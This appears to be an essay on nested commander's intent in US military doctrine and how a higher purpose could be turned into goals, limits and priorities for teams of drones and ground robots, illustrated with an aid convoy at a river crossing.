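# Nested commander's intent and the division of a higher purpose into tasks for machine teams

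## What nested intent is, and what machine teams have to do with it

A commander's intent is a short statement of what a military operation is for and how things should stand when it is over. It matters most when the plan fails, because a subordinate who knows what the plan was meant to achieve can look for another way to achieve it without waiting for new orders. Commanders at every level write such statements, and each one should serve the one above it. Officers call this nesting, and together the statements make up nested intent.

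An echelon is a level of command. A company, with just over a hundred soldiers, belongs to a battalion, and several battalions belong to a brigade. Orders grow more specific as they pass down. The brigade names a result, and by the time the order reaches a company, it specifies where to be and what to do there.

The lowest level may now be a machine team, meaning several uncrewed vehicles or software agents with one joint task. The US Army's vice chief of staff wrote in the service's *How the Army Fights* (2026) that robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence must reach units at scale, with command and control that keeps pace. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that a memo of October 1 directs the vice chief to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Giving a machine team a task is fairly easy, but it is much harder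 to give it a purpose so that it acts sensibly once the task is out of date.

### Task and purpose

*The Conduct of War*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, divides a mission into the task, which is what to do, and the intent behind it, which is why. The phrase "in order to" usually joins them. In the chapter's example, a unit is told to control a bridge in order to keep the enemy from escaping over the river. Suppose the enemy ignores the bridge and starts crossing in boats a kilometre upstream. A platoon that knows only the task would follow its order by staying at the bridge, while one that also knows the intent would go upstream to stop the crossing.

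The Marines rank the purpose above the task, because events can make a task obsolete while the reason for it still holds. A task includes a guess about how to achieve the purpose. Whoever wrote "control the bridge" assumed that the enemy would come by the bridge. The purpose, stopping the enemy at this river, doesn't depend on that assumption. It depends on a broader one, that stopping the enemy there helps the campaign, and the grounds for that are in the order one level up. So purposes can become obsolete too, though later and less often than tasks, and a subordinate who knows more of the higher commanders' purposes has a better chance of noticing. US doctrine asks people to know the intent of the commander two echelons above them.

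The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) takes its formal definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine. Intent is a clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which helps subordinates get the results the commander wants without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. The end state is the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. A commander may add key tasks, which the force as a whole must do. The Army wants the whole statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph.

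Commander's intent is part of mission command, which the same publication describes as the Army's approach to command and control that leaves decisions and execution to subordinates as far as the situation allows. Orders state the result and leave the method to them. The main argument for this approach is that nobody at headquarters knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice, and the people on the spot usually see a change first. A route that becomes impassable is one of the Army's examples of what upsets a plan. The Marines add that passing a question up the chain and waiting for the answer slows action.

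This freedom has limits, and the Army calls acting within them disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise these no longer suit the situation. Then they act to achieve the commander's intent, and report when they can. Before departing from an order, they should consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they contact their commander first. If they cannot get through, or the opportunity will not last, they must act anyway. The Army treats this as a duty, so a subordinate who keeps following a useless order because nobody changed it has failed.

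All of this doctrine was written with people in mind. The Marines say explicitly that their philosophy of command rests on human characteristics rather than on equipment or procedures. They count on officers who have trained together and can understand one another from a few familiar phrases. A lieutenant who hears "watch the bridge" infers many details that the order leaves out. When the subordinate is a machine, those details have to come from the order itself, the software, or the data used to train the software. The commander is still responsible. According to the Army, commanders can delegate authority, but they still answer for what their subordinates do.

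In a machine team, the software is the subordinate, but artificial intelligence can also help human commanders with mission command. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, work from the Army's 2019 definition and propose software that condenses reports going up the chain of command and distils guidance going down.

### What software does with a mission

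Engineers have worked on parts of this problem for decades, mostly without the military vocabulary. A hierarchical planner is software that breaks an abstract task into smaller ones until a machine can carry out each of them directly. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, give the example of an autonomous boat that looks for survivors after a tsunami. One of its tasks is to explore the coast of an island, and the planner has two recipes for this, called methods. The boat goes around the whole perimeter if it has not yet explored the coast, or covers only the rest if it has explored part of it. The planner picks a recipe whose conditions hold, replaces the task with the recipe's steps, and does the same for any step that the boat cannot carry out directly. In the standard form that *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and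 Execution* (2026) describes, people define the recipes in advance. The planner can combine them in ways those people did not list, but it has no recipe for a situation they did not foresee.

A plan for a team also has to match machines to tasks so that the team as a whole does as well as possible, which is called task allocation. This is harder when the value a machine adds depends on its teammates, as it often does. In *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering*, Martin, Butler and colleagues (2026) imagine a rescue in which a drone finds the victim and a ground vehicle brings the victim out. A drone alone is worth 0, since it can't carry anyone. A drone and a ground vehicle together are worth 100, and a second drone raises the value to 120 by speeding up the search. The paper assumes that the system's designer can supply these values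 from expertise or data, and the allocation software takes them as given. The software is not given the reason the rescue is worth 100, so if that reason no longer holds halfway through the mission, the value stays at 100 until somebody changes it.

Local replanning means that a machine, or part of a team, changes its own plan when conditions change, without a new decision from above. *Onboard Mission Replanning for Adaptive Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) gives the usual argument for it, which is that robots fail, new tasks turn up, and the link to a ground station may be too slow or too fragile to rely on. This is close to the Marines' argument for letting junior officers decide. Local replanning also carries a risk familiar to human units. A repair module may change the local assignments without updating the task structure above them, a gap that *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State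 Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) identifies in existing systems. For example, two vehicles may have moved while everyone else's plan still shows them in their old positions.

### The crossing

Imagine a town cut off beyond a river, and a convoy of 40 trucks carrying aid for it. The convoy can cross at a bridge in the north or at a ford 6 km south of it. Three drones and two ground vehicles are available to keep watch. They are directly under the battalion, where a company would be, so the brigade is two echelons above them.

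| Level | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Get 40 aid trucks over the river by 18:00 | Supply the cut-off town |
| Battalion | Keep one crossing usable from 14:00 | Let the 40 trucks get over by 18:00 |
| Machine team | Watch the north bridge | Warn the battalion of anything that threatens the crossing it is keeping open |

The orders become more specific at each level down. The brigade doesn't mind which crossing the trucks use. The battalion needs one crossing, and either will do. The word "north" first appears in the machines' task, because the battalion commander had to choose a place and chose the bridge. That was a reasonable guess, but it is the part of the order most likely to go wrong.

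The US Army lists wet gap crossings, its term for getting a force over a water obstacle, among the operations that may need closer and more centralised control, because many units have to coordinate in little time. Even there, it expects subordinates to use initiative when their orders stop making sense. But the machine team cannot respond to every surprise by going wherever it seems useful, because other people's plans depend on where it is.

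**The bridge collapses at 15:00, and the ford stays usable.** A competent lieutenant in the team's place would first report the collapse, since trucks may be minutes away from the gap. She would know that the battalion needs a crossing and that the ford is the only one left, so she would send a drone south to check the water and the banks, a ten-minute flight at 36 km/h. The ground vehicles would follow, and one drone would stay behind in case any trucks are still heading for the bridge. She would tell the battalion that she is about to do all this unless it objects, which is how the Army wants subordinates to handle such situations. She would leave the decision to reroute the convoy to someone who can see the whole operation, because another unit may need the road to the ford.

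Suppose a machine team's only instruction is "watch the north bridge". What it does after the bridge is destroyed depends on how a programmer turned those words into a test. If the test is that the cameras cover the bridge site, the five machines keep filming the rubble, because the test is still met. A more careful programmer might have required a standing bridge. In the design by Rizzo and colleagues, every goal has one condition under which it has succeeded and another under which it is unachievable, and the software drops the goal when either holds, so the machines would stop filming. But when their agent finds no other plan and no other goal, it stays idle until the situation changes. The software can form new goals that serve a higher one, but only if somebody has supplied the higher one. Nothing in "watch the north bridge" gives the machines a reason to turn to the ford. That reason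 comes from the battalion's task, to keep one crossing usable, which the machines never received.

**The convoy finishes crossing the bridge at 16:30, with 90 minutes to spare.** The original reason for watching the bridge is gone. The lieutenant can't tell from the brigade's purpose whether the empty trucks will come back the same way that evening, but there is no emergency, so she has time to ask before leaving. She reports that the convoy has crossed, offers her five machines for other work, and stays until she has an answer.

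A team given only the task "watch the north bridge" keeps watching until its batteries run out or someone remembers to stop it. The same pair of conditions could help here, because the software drops a goal if it comes true before the plan for it has finished. But the condition would have to be that 40 trucks have crossed, and the task doesn't mention trucks.

The battalion could have handled both events without stating a purpose by writing a better task, such as "Watch whichever crossing is usable until the last truck is over." A better task is probably the easier fix for events people can foresee, but it helps less with those nobody foresaw. The Army states a purpose because no plan can account for every possibility. Rizzo and colleagues give nearly the same reason for software that reasons about its own goals: sometimes nobody can specify beforehand which goal an agent should pursue in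 every contingency. How much a stated purpose adds to a well-written task depends on how often unforeseen events occur and whether the machines can use the purpose when they do.

Getting five machines to act as the lieutenant would takes several steps, any of which can fail. The commanders have to write purposes that someone two levels down can use. Somebody then has to turn those purposes into goals, limits and priorities that software can check. A planner breaks these into subgoals, which are conditions that help bring about a higher goal, and someone has to make sure that the subgoals together still achieve the purpose. An allocation method, or an orchestrator that turns an operator's statement of the mission into tasks, divides the work among the drones and the ground vehicles. Once the machines start changing their own plans, they need rules for which changes they may make alone and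 whom they must tell. Finally, someone has to test the machines in simulation or on a training ground, for example by collapsing the bridge at 15:00 or bringing the convoy over at 16:30, and see what they do next.

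## Writing a purpose that people two levels down can use

In the crossing example, the machine team films the rubble because nobody has told it what the battalion or the brigade is trying to do. Armies try to spare human subordinates this problem by having commanders write their intent for readers two echelons down and having subordinates learn the intent of the commander two echelons up. The U.S. Army asks for both in its 2019 manual. Each commander's intent should nest within the intent two levels up, and soldiers two echelons down should easily remember and clearly understand it, even without an order in front of them. The U.S. Marine Corps specifies the number of levels only for the upward direction, where subordinates should understand the intent of the commander "at least two levels up".

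Different people do the work in each direction. The Marines divide it between seniors, who have to make their purposes perfectly clear, and subordinate commanders, who should ask for a purpose when they receive a task without a clear one. A machine team can do very little from its end, so most of the work falls on the people who write the purpose. The team won't ask what a task is for unless somebody has programmed it to refuse tasks that arrive without a purpose, and it can't pick up the brigade commander's thinking from informal conversation.

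### Where the rule comes from

The practice of stating intent is much older than the idea of writing it for people two levels down. Patterson's 1995 history, *Commander's Intent*, traces the practice to the nineteenth-century German army. It entered US doctrine in 1905, when the Army's format for orders included a paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Eben Swift, the officer who had adapted that format from German models, wrote in 1906 that no subordinate outside the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions.

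The practice had largely dropped out of the manuals by the Vietnam War and returned in the U.S. Army's *Operations* (1982). There the Army described intent in half a sentence as what commanders want to happen to the enemy, and required it to be consistent with their superiors' intent. A subordinate commander had to understand his own commander's intent and the overall mission of the force. By the 1993 edition, the Army specified that intent "must be understood two echelons below the issuing commander", as quoted in the magazine *Armchair General*.

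Sources disagree about the years in between. Ryan, a US Army major, wrote in the 1997 monograph *Initiative and Intent* that no edition of the manual described intent before 1993. Patterson finds a definition in the 1986 edition, similar to one that the writers of the 1982 manual included in their draft but that was never published. Either way, for much of the 1980s officers were told to convey their intent but had little guidance on what that meant.

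Ryan also shows how a battalion commander applies the rule by starting his mission analysis with the mission and intent of the division, two levels up. In 1988 the Army's training command told units to copy the next higher commander's mission and concept word for word into their own orders. A company commander could then read the brigade's wording in the battalion's order instead of relying on the battalion's paraphrase.

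The Army does not seem to have replaced the 2019 manual. A draft reference list by the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), which works with the US Army in Europe and Africa, still listed it in March with its original date. British officers follow a similar rule and speak of intent "one up" and "two up". NATO's joint doctrine also has an annex on commander's intent, which *The Operational Commander's Intent* reproduces. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command goes beyond two levels and calls for thorough understanding of the commander's intent "at every level of command".

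### Why two levels

The Army and the Marines both state the rule without explaining why the number is two, but one can reconstruct the case for it.

If subordinates know only the purpose stated by the level directly above them, they can't catch a mistake that level made in passing down a higher purpose. Suppose the battalion's staff shortens "keep one crossing usable" to "keep the north bridge usable". The change looks harmless in the morning, when everyone expects to use that bridge. After the bridge collapses, a team that knows only the battalion's version would stay where it is and watch for engineers. A team that also knows the brigade wants 40 trucks over the river could see that the battalion's wording no longer serves the brigade's purpose, and report that the ford is still open.

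The higher purpose also clarifies vague words. The battalion's own vehicles may get through the ford where a loaded aid truck would get stuck. The battalion's sentence doesn't specify whether the ford would then count as a usable crossing, but the brigade's sentence mentions the trucks, so it wouldn't.

Passing down every commander's intent from the top would give soldiers too much to remember. If each level contributes a paragraph, a company under a battalion, brigade, division and corps has four, and the Army wants soldiers to know the intent from memory. Purposes also become less useful to a junior unit the higher they originate. The Marines observe that senior commanders look weeks or months ahead, while junior commanders deal with the coming hours or even minutes. A division commander may want the whole region supplied before winter, which is a good reason to help the town but will rarely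 help decide which way three drones should fly this afternoon.

Patterson reports that the nineteenth-century Germans passed the highest commander's intentions only to the headquarters that needed them, partly for security. They also thought a battle could change so quickly that subordinates who knew too much of the original plan might be slow to carry out changes to it, or lose heart. The security argument applies to machines in much the same way, since whoever recovers a crashed drone may also recover what is in its memory.

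Two levels is a compromise between these considerations, and for some operations one or three might well do better.

### What commanders write

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, collected 97 intent statements in the early 1990s. The shortest was 21 words long and the longest was 484, with most between 76 and 200. The longest would take about three minutes to read aloud, which is a lot to remember under pressure.

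Statements of intent are often long because they include method. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California took pride in writing clear statements that followed doctrine. He opened one of them with a purpose, protecting the corps's rear and the build-up of friendly forces behind him, and closed it with an end state. In the long middle section, he named the hill that one battalion would secure and the corridor it would block, and explained how artillery and mines would push the enemy into the path of another battalion. This leaves the first battalion's commander no room to succeed in a different way, because if he can't take that hill, he has failed to carry out the intent, even if the enemy never gets near the corps.

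Later in the same exercise, one of the battalion commanders asked the brigade commander what the battalion was really supposed to do. Somewhat annoyed, the brigade commander pointed to one job and said that unless the battalion got it right, the brigade's main force would not get through. His answer gave a task and a purpose in two sentences, and it was arguably a better intent than the one he had laboured over.

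He was not unusual. In the 1990s, combat officers studying at two Army schools disagreed about whether intent should have five elements or two, and whether it should follow a structured process or stay informal. Ettore wrote in *Commander's Intent Defined* that it was extremely rare to find two Marines with the same idea of what intent was. Ryan blames the Army's staff college for some of the confusion, because it kept teaching a formula that included method and acceptable risk after the 1993 manual had limited intent to purpose and end state. Most commanders in the field used that formula. In 1997 the Army explicitly removed method and risk from intent.

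Ryan asked what somebody who has to improvise needs to know. His answer was the purpose of the whole force, the results that purpose requires, and how the person's own unit fits with its neighbours. The first two belong in the intent. The last belongs in the concept of operations, the part of an order that describes how the commander expects events to unfold. An order can therefore describe method, but a subordinate should be able to tell which sentences describe a plan that may fail and which describe what must still happen if it does.

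### An intent for the crossing

A brigade commander in a hurry might write that the battalion will hold the north bridge from 14:00, that drones will watch the approaches, and that the convoy will cross in four groups of ten. These instructions describe only the method, so they become useless if the bridge collapses.

She can get from there to an intent by asking what each item is for. Holding the bridge lets the trucks cross. Crossing lets them supply the town. If she asks again, the answer belongs to the division commander, so she stops. Then she adds the key tasks. The Army wants the purpose of each one alongside it, and doesn't want key tasks to be assignments for particular units. Finally she describes how things should stand at the end. The result could read like this:

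> We are moving aid to a town that the river has cut off. One crossing, no matter which, must stay usable until the trucks are over, because they have no other way to the town. By 18:00 I want all 40 trucks on the far bank, loaded and able to drive on. If we run late, we keep going, because a late truck still helps the town. I would rather be late than lose a truck in the river.

This statement is 79 words long, near the bottom of the range where most of Klein's statements fell. It names no units, and the only places it mentions are the river and the town. The last sentence is needed because the order contains a number and a deadline that look equally firm. Only the commander knows which one to relax if they conflict. If she doesn't say, a subordinate will have to guess which, at ten to six, with trucks queuing at the bank.

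The battalion commander then writes his own, which has to nest in hers:

> Brigade is getting 40 aid trucks over the river to supply a town that is cut off. Our part is to give them a crossing that a loaded truck can use, from 14:00 until the last truck is across. If we lose one crossing, we open the other. We are done when the last truck is across and brigade has confirmed that the convoy will not come back this way tonight.

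His first sentence repeats the brigade's purpose, so the purpose reaches the machine team's level even if the brigade's own statement does not. The second defines "usable" in a way that somebody can check by looking at a truck. The third comes close to prescribing a method, but it is worth keeping because the battalion is the unit that has to open the other crossing, and the sentence does not specify how. The last sentence covers the convoy that finishes at 16:30, when the lieutenant in the team's place could not tell whether the empty trucks would return.

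At the lowest level, the machine team's order becomes "Watch the north bridge in order to warn the battalion of anything that threatens the crossing it is keeping open", with both statements attached. The order now contains a reason to look at the ford when the bridge falls, though whether the team's software can use that reason is a separate problem.

The Army wants commanders to write the intent paragraph personally and, where they can, deliver it face to face, so that subordinates can immediately ask about anything unclear. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, drafted the intention in his Second World War orders himself and left the rest to people who wrote orders better than he did.

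An older check is to have the subordinate write back. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and get as far as he could into the enemy's country. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The part of Grant's letter printed in the manual does not mention this. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman had worked out what his own campaign had to do for the others, which he could not have learned if Sherman had only written "understood".

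### Whether subordinates can use it

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, tested whether subordinates act on their commander's intent when the plan breaks down, and published the results in 2000.

Four active-duty battalions took part, two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back to him. The company commanders thought the exercise was practice in developing orders, and only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew it was about intent.

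An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the battalion commander's statement of intent gave enough information to guide a response. Each battalion commander described how he expected his company commanders to react, each company commander described what he would do, and the battalion commander then judged whether their answers matched his expectations.

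Sixteen company commanders with two reports each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of them matched, or 53%.

Even that figure comes from a generous count. In three of the 17 matches, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right answer by coincidence. In another three, his decision differed substantially from the one his superior had described, but the superior accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 matches remain, or 34%.

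The company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion's order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving.

Those who didn't match generally made no reference to the intent statement at all. Beyond that, they failed in different ways:

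- Some got the tactics wrong. One decided to reposition his company when there was no time to do it, and the enemy would have caught him in the flank on the way.
- A few could not tolerate the uncertainty, and decided to do nothing until they knew more.
- Some had reports on enemy units and left them out of their picture of the battle.
- Some kept to their assigned mission when a major surprise on a neighbouring part of the battlefield put the higher goals at risk.
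- In some cases the company commander and the battalion commander disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant. If they define "delay" differently, the subordinate can follow his order exactly as he understands it and still do the wrong thing.

Better wording might have helped with the last of these. It would hardly have helped someone who never looked at the statement, and it would not have helped the officer who misjudged how long it takes to move a company.

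The figures measure how often company commanders agreed with their superior. Those who disagreed may sometimes have had the better idea, but the battles weren't fought, so the results can't show this. It was also a paper exercise, with no exhaustion and no enemy. Conditions were favourable in other ways, since the company commanders had a week with the order and had briefed their plans to the man who wrote it. Those briefings evidently didn't reveal the misunderstandings, perhaps because a briefing covers what a subordinate will do if the plan works, while intent is meant to guide him if it fails.

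Shattuck divides the use of commander's intent into four parts: formulating it, communicating it, interpreting it and implementing it. The senior commander is responsible for the first two and the subordinate for the last two. Army schools had students practise writing intent but gave them almost no practice in the rest. Interpreting intent is hard even for careful subordinates, because the commander writes it with one picture of the battle in mind and they need it only once that picture has changed.

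His remedy was to turn the experiment into training. A battalion's executive officer writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded too early. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do, the subordinates do the same separately, and then they all watch the recordings together to compare their reasoning as well as their answers. This would expose matches that were only luck and disagreements over "delay".

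Shattuck measured only the step from battalion to company, but his figure also allows a rough estimate for two levels. If each handover preserves the intent 53% of the time, and errors at different levels are independent, two handovers in a row preserve it about 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53). On the strict count of 34%, the result is about 12%.

If the company reads the brigade's own words and understands them as well as the battalion does, it gets the brigade's intent right 53% of the time, compared with 28% when the battalion relays it. In about 25% of cases (0.47 × 0.53), the battalion has the brigade's intent wrong and the company has it right, so the company could act as a check on the battalion by noticing the mistake and asking about it.

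The weak assumption here is that the battalion and the company misread the brigade's sentence independently. An ambiguous sentence may well mislead both in the same way. In that case the relay loses less than calculated, but the company catches fewer of the battalion's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Two software agents built on the same model could be an extreme case.

### When everyone knows the goal and nobody coordinates

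In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his commanders about as much freedom as a general can. He described pointing to the Suez Canal on a map, giving a unit its axis of advance and 48 hours to get there, and telling its commander not to signal for more men, arms or vehicles. The objective was very clear, but Dayan had given up nearly all his ability to influence the battle. At one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought to capture an objective. He later wrote that "our capacity for misadventure [was] limitless", and blamed the emphasis on improvisation and the lack of a strong controlling hand.

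Dayan's brigades may have lacked information rather than needed tighter control. They seem to have had the first two kinds of information on Ryan's list but not the kind about neighbours. Every brigade knew where it was going, but the idle one apparently had no reason to think another brigade's fight concerned it.

American doctrine handles this with the main effort, the one unit whose success the commander says matters most at the moment. All the others support it. In its 1982 manual, the U.S. Army explains that this links each subordinate commander's actions to those of the units around him while still permitting initiative. The Marines tell subordinates facing a decision to ask how they can best support the main effort. A brigade watching two others fight would have had an answer to that question. At the river, the main effort is whichever unit is keeping open the crossing that the trucks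 are using. It changes when the battalion switches from the bridge to the ford, and the machine team has to be told.

Commanders can also keep the power to intervene without using it all the time. Ryan describes what the Israelis called optional control, a system that US officers studied after the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Subordinates had as much independence as possible, and headquarters could step in whenever it chose. This requires good junior commanders, a great deal of mutual trust, and working communications.

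Good communications tempt commanders to direct their subordinates' moves instead of explaining their intent. In Vietnam, Patterson notes, battalion commanders and their superiors could hover above a company's fight in a helicopter and direct it by radio. Because they were choosing the company commander's moves for him, they had little need to explain their long-range intentions, and the practice of conveying intent withered. A battalion with a live video feed from three drones is in much the same position. It can steer them by hand all afternoon and not discover until the link drops that they have no usable purpose.

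A commander can also tighten or loosen control of a unit during an operation without changing the intent. The Army's example is an air assault, which needs precise timing while the helicopters fly in and land, but much less once the troops are on the ground. At the crossing, the battalion could reasonably forbid the ground vehicles to move without permission while trucks are on the approach road, where a vehicle in the wrong place blocks everyone, and let them move freely the rest of the time.

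### What people leave unsaid

Some writers think trust between commanders and subordinates matters more than the intent statement. J. L. Silva, writing in 1989 about the German tradition of mission command, called it a philosophy and a social norm of the German army rather than a set of procedures. It depended on the superior trusting the subordinate to use his judgement, and on the subordinate trusting the superior to back whatever he did in good faith. That trust came from knowing each officer personally, including which ones needed more detailed instructions. Shattuck complained that the Americans had adopted the statement without the rest of the tradition, since the 1993 manual defines intent without discussing trust or personal knowledge of subordinates.

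The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguish explicit intent, which a commander says or writes, from implicit intent, the unspoken expectations behind it that come from personal experience, military training and the wider culture. People can coordinate on a short order because they already share much of the implicit intent. The Marines rely on this too, and they want commanders to talk to subordinates in person where possible, because tone of voice and gestures also carry meaning.

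Shattuck's results give this view mixed support. The disputes over "delay" fit it well, since both officers had read the same word but understood it differently. But Shattuck found no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander matched him more often, as they should have if shared background came mostly from time together. Their service ranged from one week to 21 months. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a link, and months on the job are a poor measure of trust, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who expects familiarity to build up by itself. Shattuck advised commanders to work at it deliberately by explaining how they reached a decision as well as what it was, so that subordinates learn to reason in a similar way.

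Patterson also argues that by 1993 intent had become a paragraph that a commander issued at the start and subordinates consulted from then on, with no provision for changing it. Swift had expected commanders to update their intentions during the battle, in person or through staff officers posted around the field. Human subordinates can partly make up for a fixed statement by overhearing things on the radio and noticing when the tone at headquarters changes. If the brigade decides at 16:00 that medical supplies must cross first, a lieutenant will probably find out. A machine team will keep using the morning's statement until somebody sends a new one.

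An intent written for a machine team has to state far more explicitly than one written for a lieutenant, but the statement must stay short for the people who also use it. One solution is to keep the paragraph as it is and attach a separate list of what a competent officer would have taken for granted. In the river example, the list would begin by defining "usable": how deep the water at the ford may be, how soft the banks may be, and what a loaded truck weighs.

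## Turning the purpose into goals, limits and priorities that software can check

A ground vehicle with a depth sensor can check the water at the ford once someone has written down the maximum depth allowed. The rest of the commander's intent must also be written as conditions that software can test. Wood, Zaientz and colleagues (2004), in *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control*, explained that this is laborious because people fill in what an order leaves out, but robots needed every detail spelled out, and again whenever the plan changed. Language models can now fill in many of those details, but a commander still needs a fixed reference to check the models' interpretation against.

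### How much the machine has to work out

What to store depends on what the machine is supposed to do with it. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts robot behaviour into seven types, roughly by how much the robot has to infer. The table applies these types to the crossing, and each row adds to the needs of the rows above it.

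| Type of behaviour | At the crossing | What the software needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Drive to the north bridge and watch" | A list of commands, a route, a map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Watch from behind the parked truck" | A way to recognise objects and to settle whose "behind" is meant |
| 3. Performance condition | "Get there without being seen" | How terrain and movement affect the condition |
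| 4. Determining the task | "Find out whether trucks can cross" | Which objects matter, which actions help, what to look at first |
| 5. Adapting the assignment | The bridge falls and the team turns to the ford | A ranking of tasks, the stages of the mission, the end state |
| 6. Several humans | The battalion and the convoy leader both send requests | Who has which role, and whose input comes first |
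| 7. No regular human input | "Keep the battalion informed until the convoy is over" | Goals and an end state much like a commander's intent, and a model of risks and rewards |

Holder thinks only type 4 and above test intent, because in the lower types the robot still gets exact instructions. The lieutenant's response to the collapse is type 5.

One robot from an earlier project had orders to go to the back door of a building and watch for people. It was slow, and an enemy ran past it along the side of the building. The robot did not treat this as important, although it had been sent to find out whether anyone left by the back. When Holder asked colleagues on the research programme what intent meant for their work, most answered with settings such as location, speed and urgency. Holder counted only one early reply that mentioned purpose or goals. Those settings would have got the robot to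 the door faster, but they would not have included the reason for sending it there.

### A condition to bring about

The simplest form of intent to store is a goal condition, a statement about the world that software can evaluate as true or false. The battalion's could be:

> usable(bridge) or usable(ford)

The condition prescribes no method, so a planner can consider any actions that would make it true, such as clearing either crossing if both were blocked. It doesn't specify when or for how long a crossing must be usable, what the crossing is needed for, or what may be given up to make it usable.

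It also fails the machine team at 15:00. When the bridge collapses the ford is still usable, so the condition is still true, and software that acts only to make it true has nothing to do. The team was never going to repair a crossing anyway. Its job is to keep the battalion informed, so its goal condition should describe what the battalion knows:

> for at least one crossing, the battalion has a report less than 15 minutes old that a loaded truck can use it, and no later report to the contrary

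This becomes false when the team reports the collapse, and a drone can make it true again by flying to the ford and looking.

*A Command-by-Intent Architecture for Battlefield Information Acquisition Systems* (Lee, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes a network designed around needs of this kind. The system shares a high-level statement of the information a decision requires with the relevant nodes (connected devices). The nodes decide among themselves which data to fetch, which sources to contact, and what to store and forward. In a preliminary evaluation, where the nodes tracked a target in a scenario based on a NATO mission, delegating those choices saved network capacity and raised the mission's success rate. In the river example, a stated need for information about a usable crossing would still apply once the bridge was gone, and the nodes could use whichever sensor is nearest the ford.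 But the system can choose only how to meet the need, and a person still has to state the right one.

George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* borrows a similar idea from computer networking. The project aims to create several ways to achieve the commander's intent as conditions change, instead of fixing the structure in advance as designers usually do.

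### Limits on the method

A hard limit, or constraint, rules out every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise. For example, "Stay out of the town" becomes an area on the map that no vehicle may enter. The limit still applies after a task fails, so whatever the team does next must keep its vehicles out of the town. But a limit alone doesn't require the team to do anything, so five machines parked in a field outside the town would satisfy this one.

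The boundary also doesn't record why the brigade set it. Suppose the brigade wants vehicles out of the town because they would block the streets where people will hand out the aid. A drone wouldn't block the streets, so it could safely cut across a corner of the town to look at the far bank. But if the reason is that drones frighten the residents, the brigade wants to keep the drones in particular out. The map shows the same line in both cases, and the software applies it to all five machines.

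Several limits together may rule out every plan. This is useful to know because it means a commander has to give something up, but the limits alone don't show which of them matters least.

### Priorities and numbers

The brigade commander said, "I would rather be late than lose a truck in the river." Software can store this priority in two ways.

One way to set priorities is a strict ranking, in which avoiding the loss of a truck always beats avoiding delay. Applied literally, this ranking would keep the convoy on the near bank forever, because every crossing carries some risk of losing a truck and no delay could justify that risk. The other way is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that software can add up gains and losses.

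Suppose eight trucks are waiting at the ford at 17:50 and software is advising the battalion. If they cross now, they will arrive on time, but each has a 5% chance of being lost. If they wait for the water to drop, they will all cross safely but arrive an hour late. The battalion's staff have set the score at 10 points for each truck delivered, minus 1 point per truck for every ten minutes of delay, minus *L* points for each truck lost.

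- Crossing now delivers 7.6 trucks on average and loses 0.4, which scores 76 − 0.4*L*.
- Waiting delivers all eight trucks, each an hour late, which scores 80 − 48 = 32.

The two are equal when *L* is 110. The software recommends sending the trucks into the river if someone enters 100 for *L*, and waiting if they enter 120. The commander never gave a number. Her sentence supports waiting in this case, but it doesn't settle what to do if the risk is 0.1% and the delay lasts until morning.

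A utility function is probably the most useful of these forms once a task has failed, because it can rank whatever options are left, including bad ones. But it does not record the reasons for its numbers, so the rescue is still worth 100 after the reason for it has gone.

Some evidence suggests that priorities help people. Holder describes a 2007 experiment in which Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk and cost. The statements that gave priorities improved both shared interpretation and the ability to adapt. Holder suggests, though the experiment did not test this, that transparent priorities could guide robots too and would help the operator follow what the robots are doing.

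### Statements about time

A goal condition describes a single state of the world, but the battalion wants a crossing to stay usable for hours. Temporal logic can express this with operators such as "always", which means that a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually", which means that it holds at some moment. Textbooks write these as G and F, or as a box and a diamond, and some versions of the logic attach clock times to them. Computer scientists have used temporal logic since the late 1970s to specify what a program must never do and what it must eventually do.

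At the crossing, "eventually, by 18:00, 40 trucks are over" expresses the brigade's deadline, and "always, no vehicle is in the town" expresses the limit. The team's own task might become:

> always, from 14:00 to 18:00: watched(bridge) or watched(ford)

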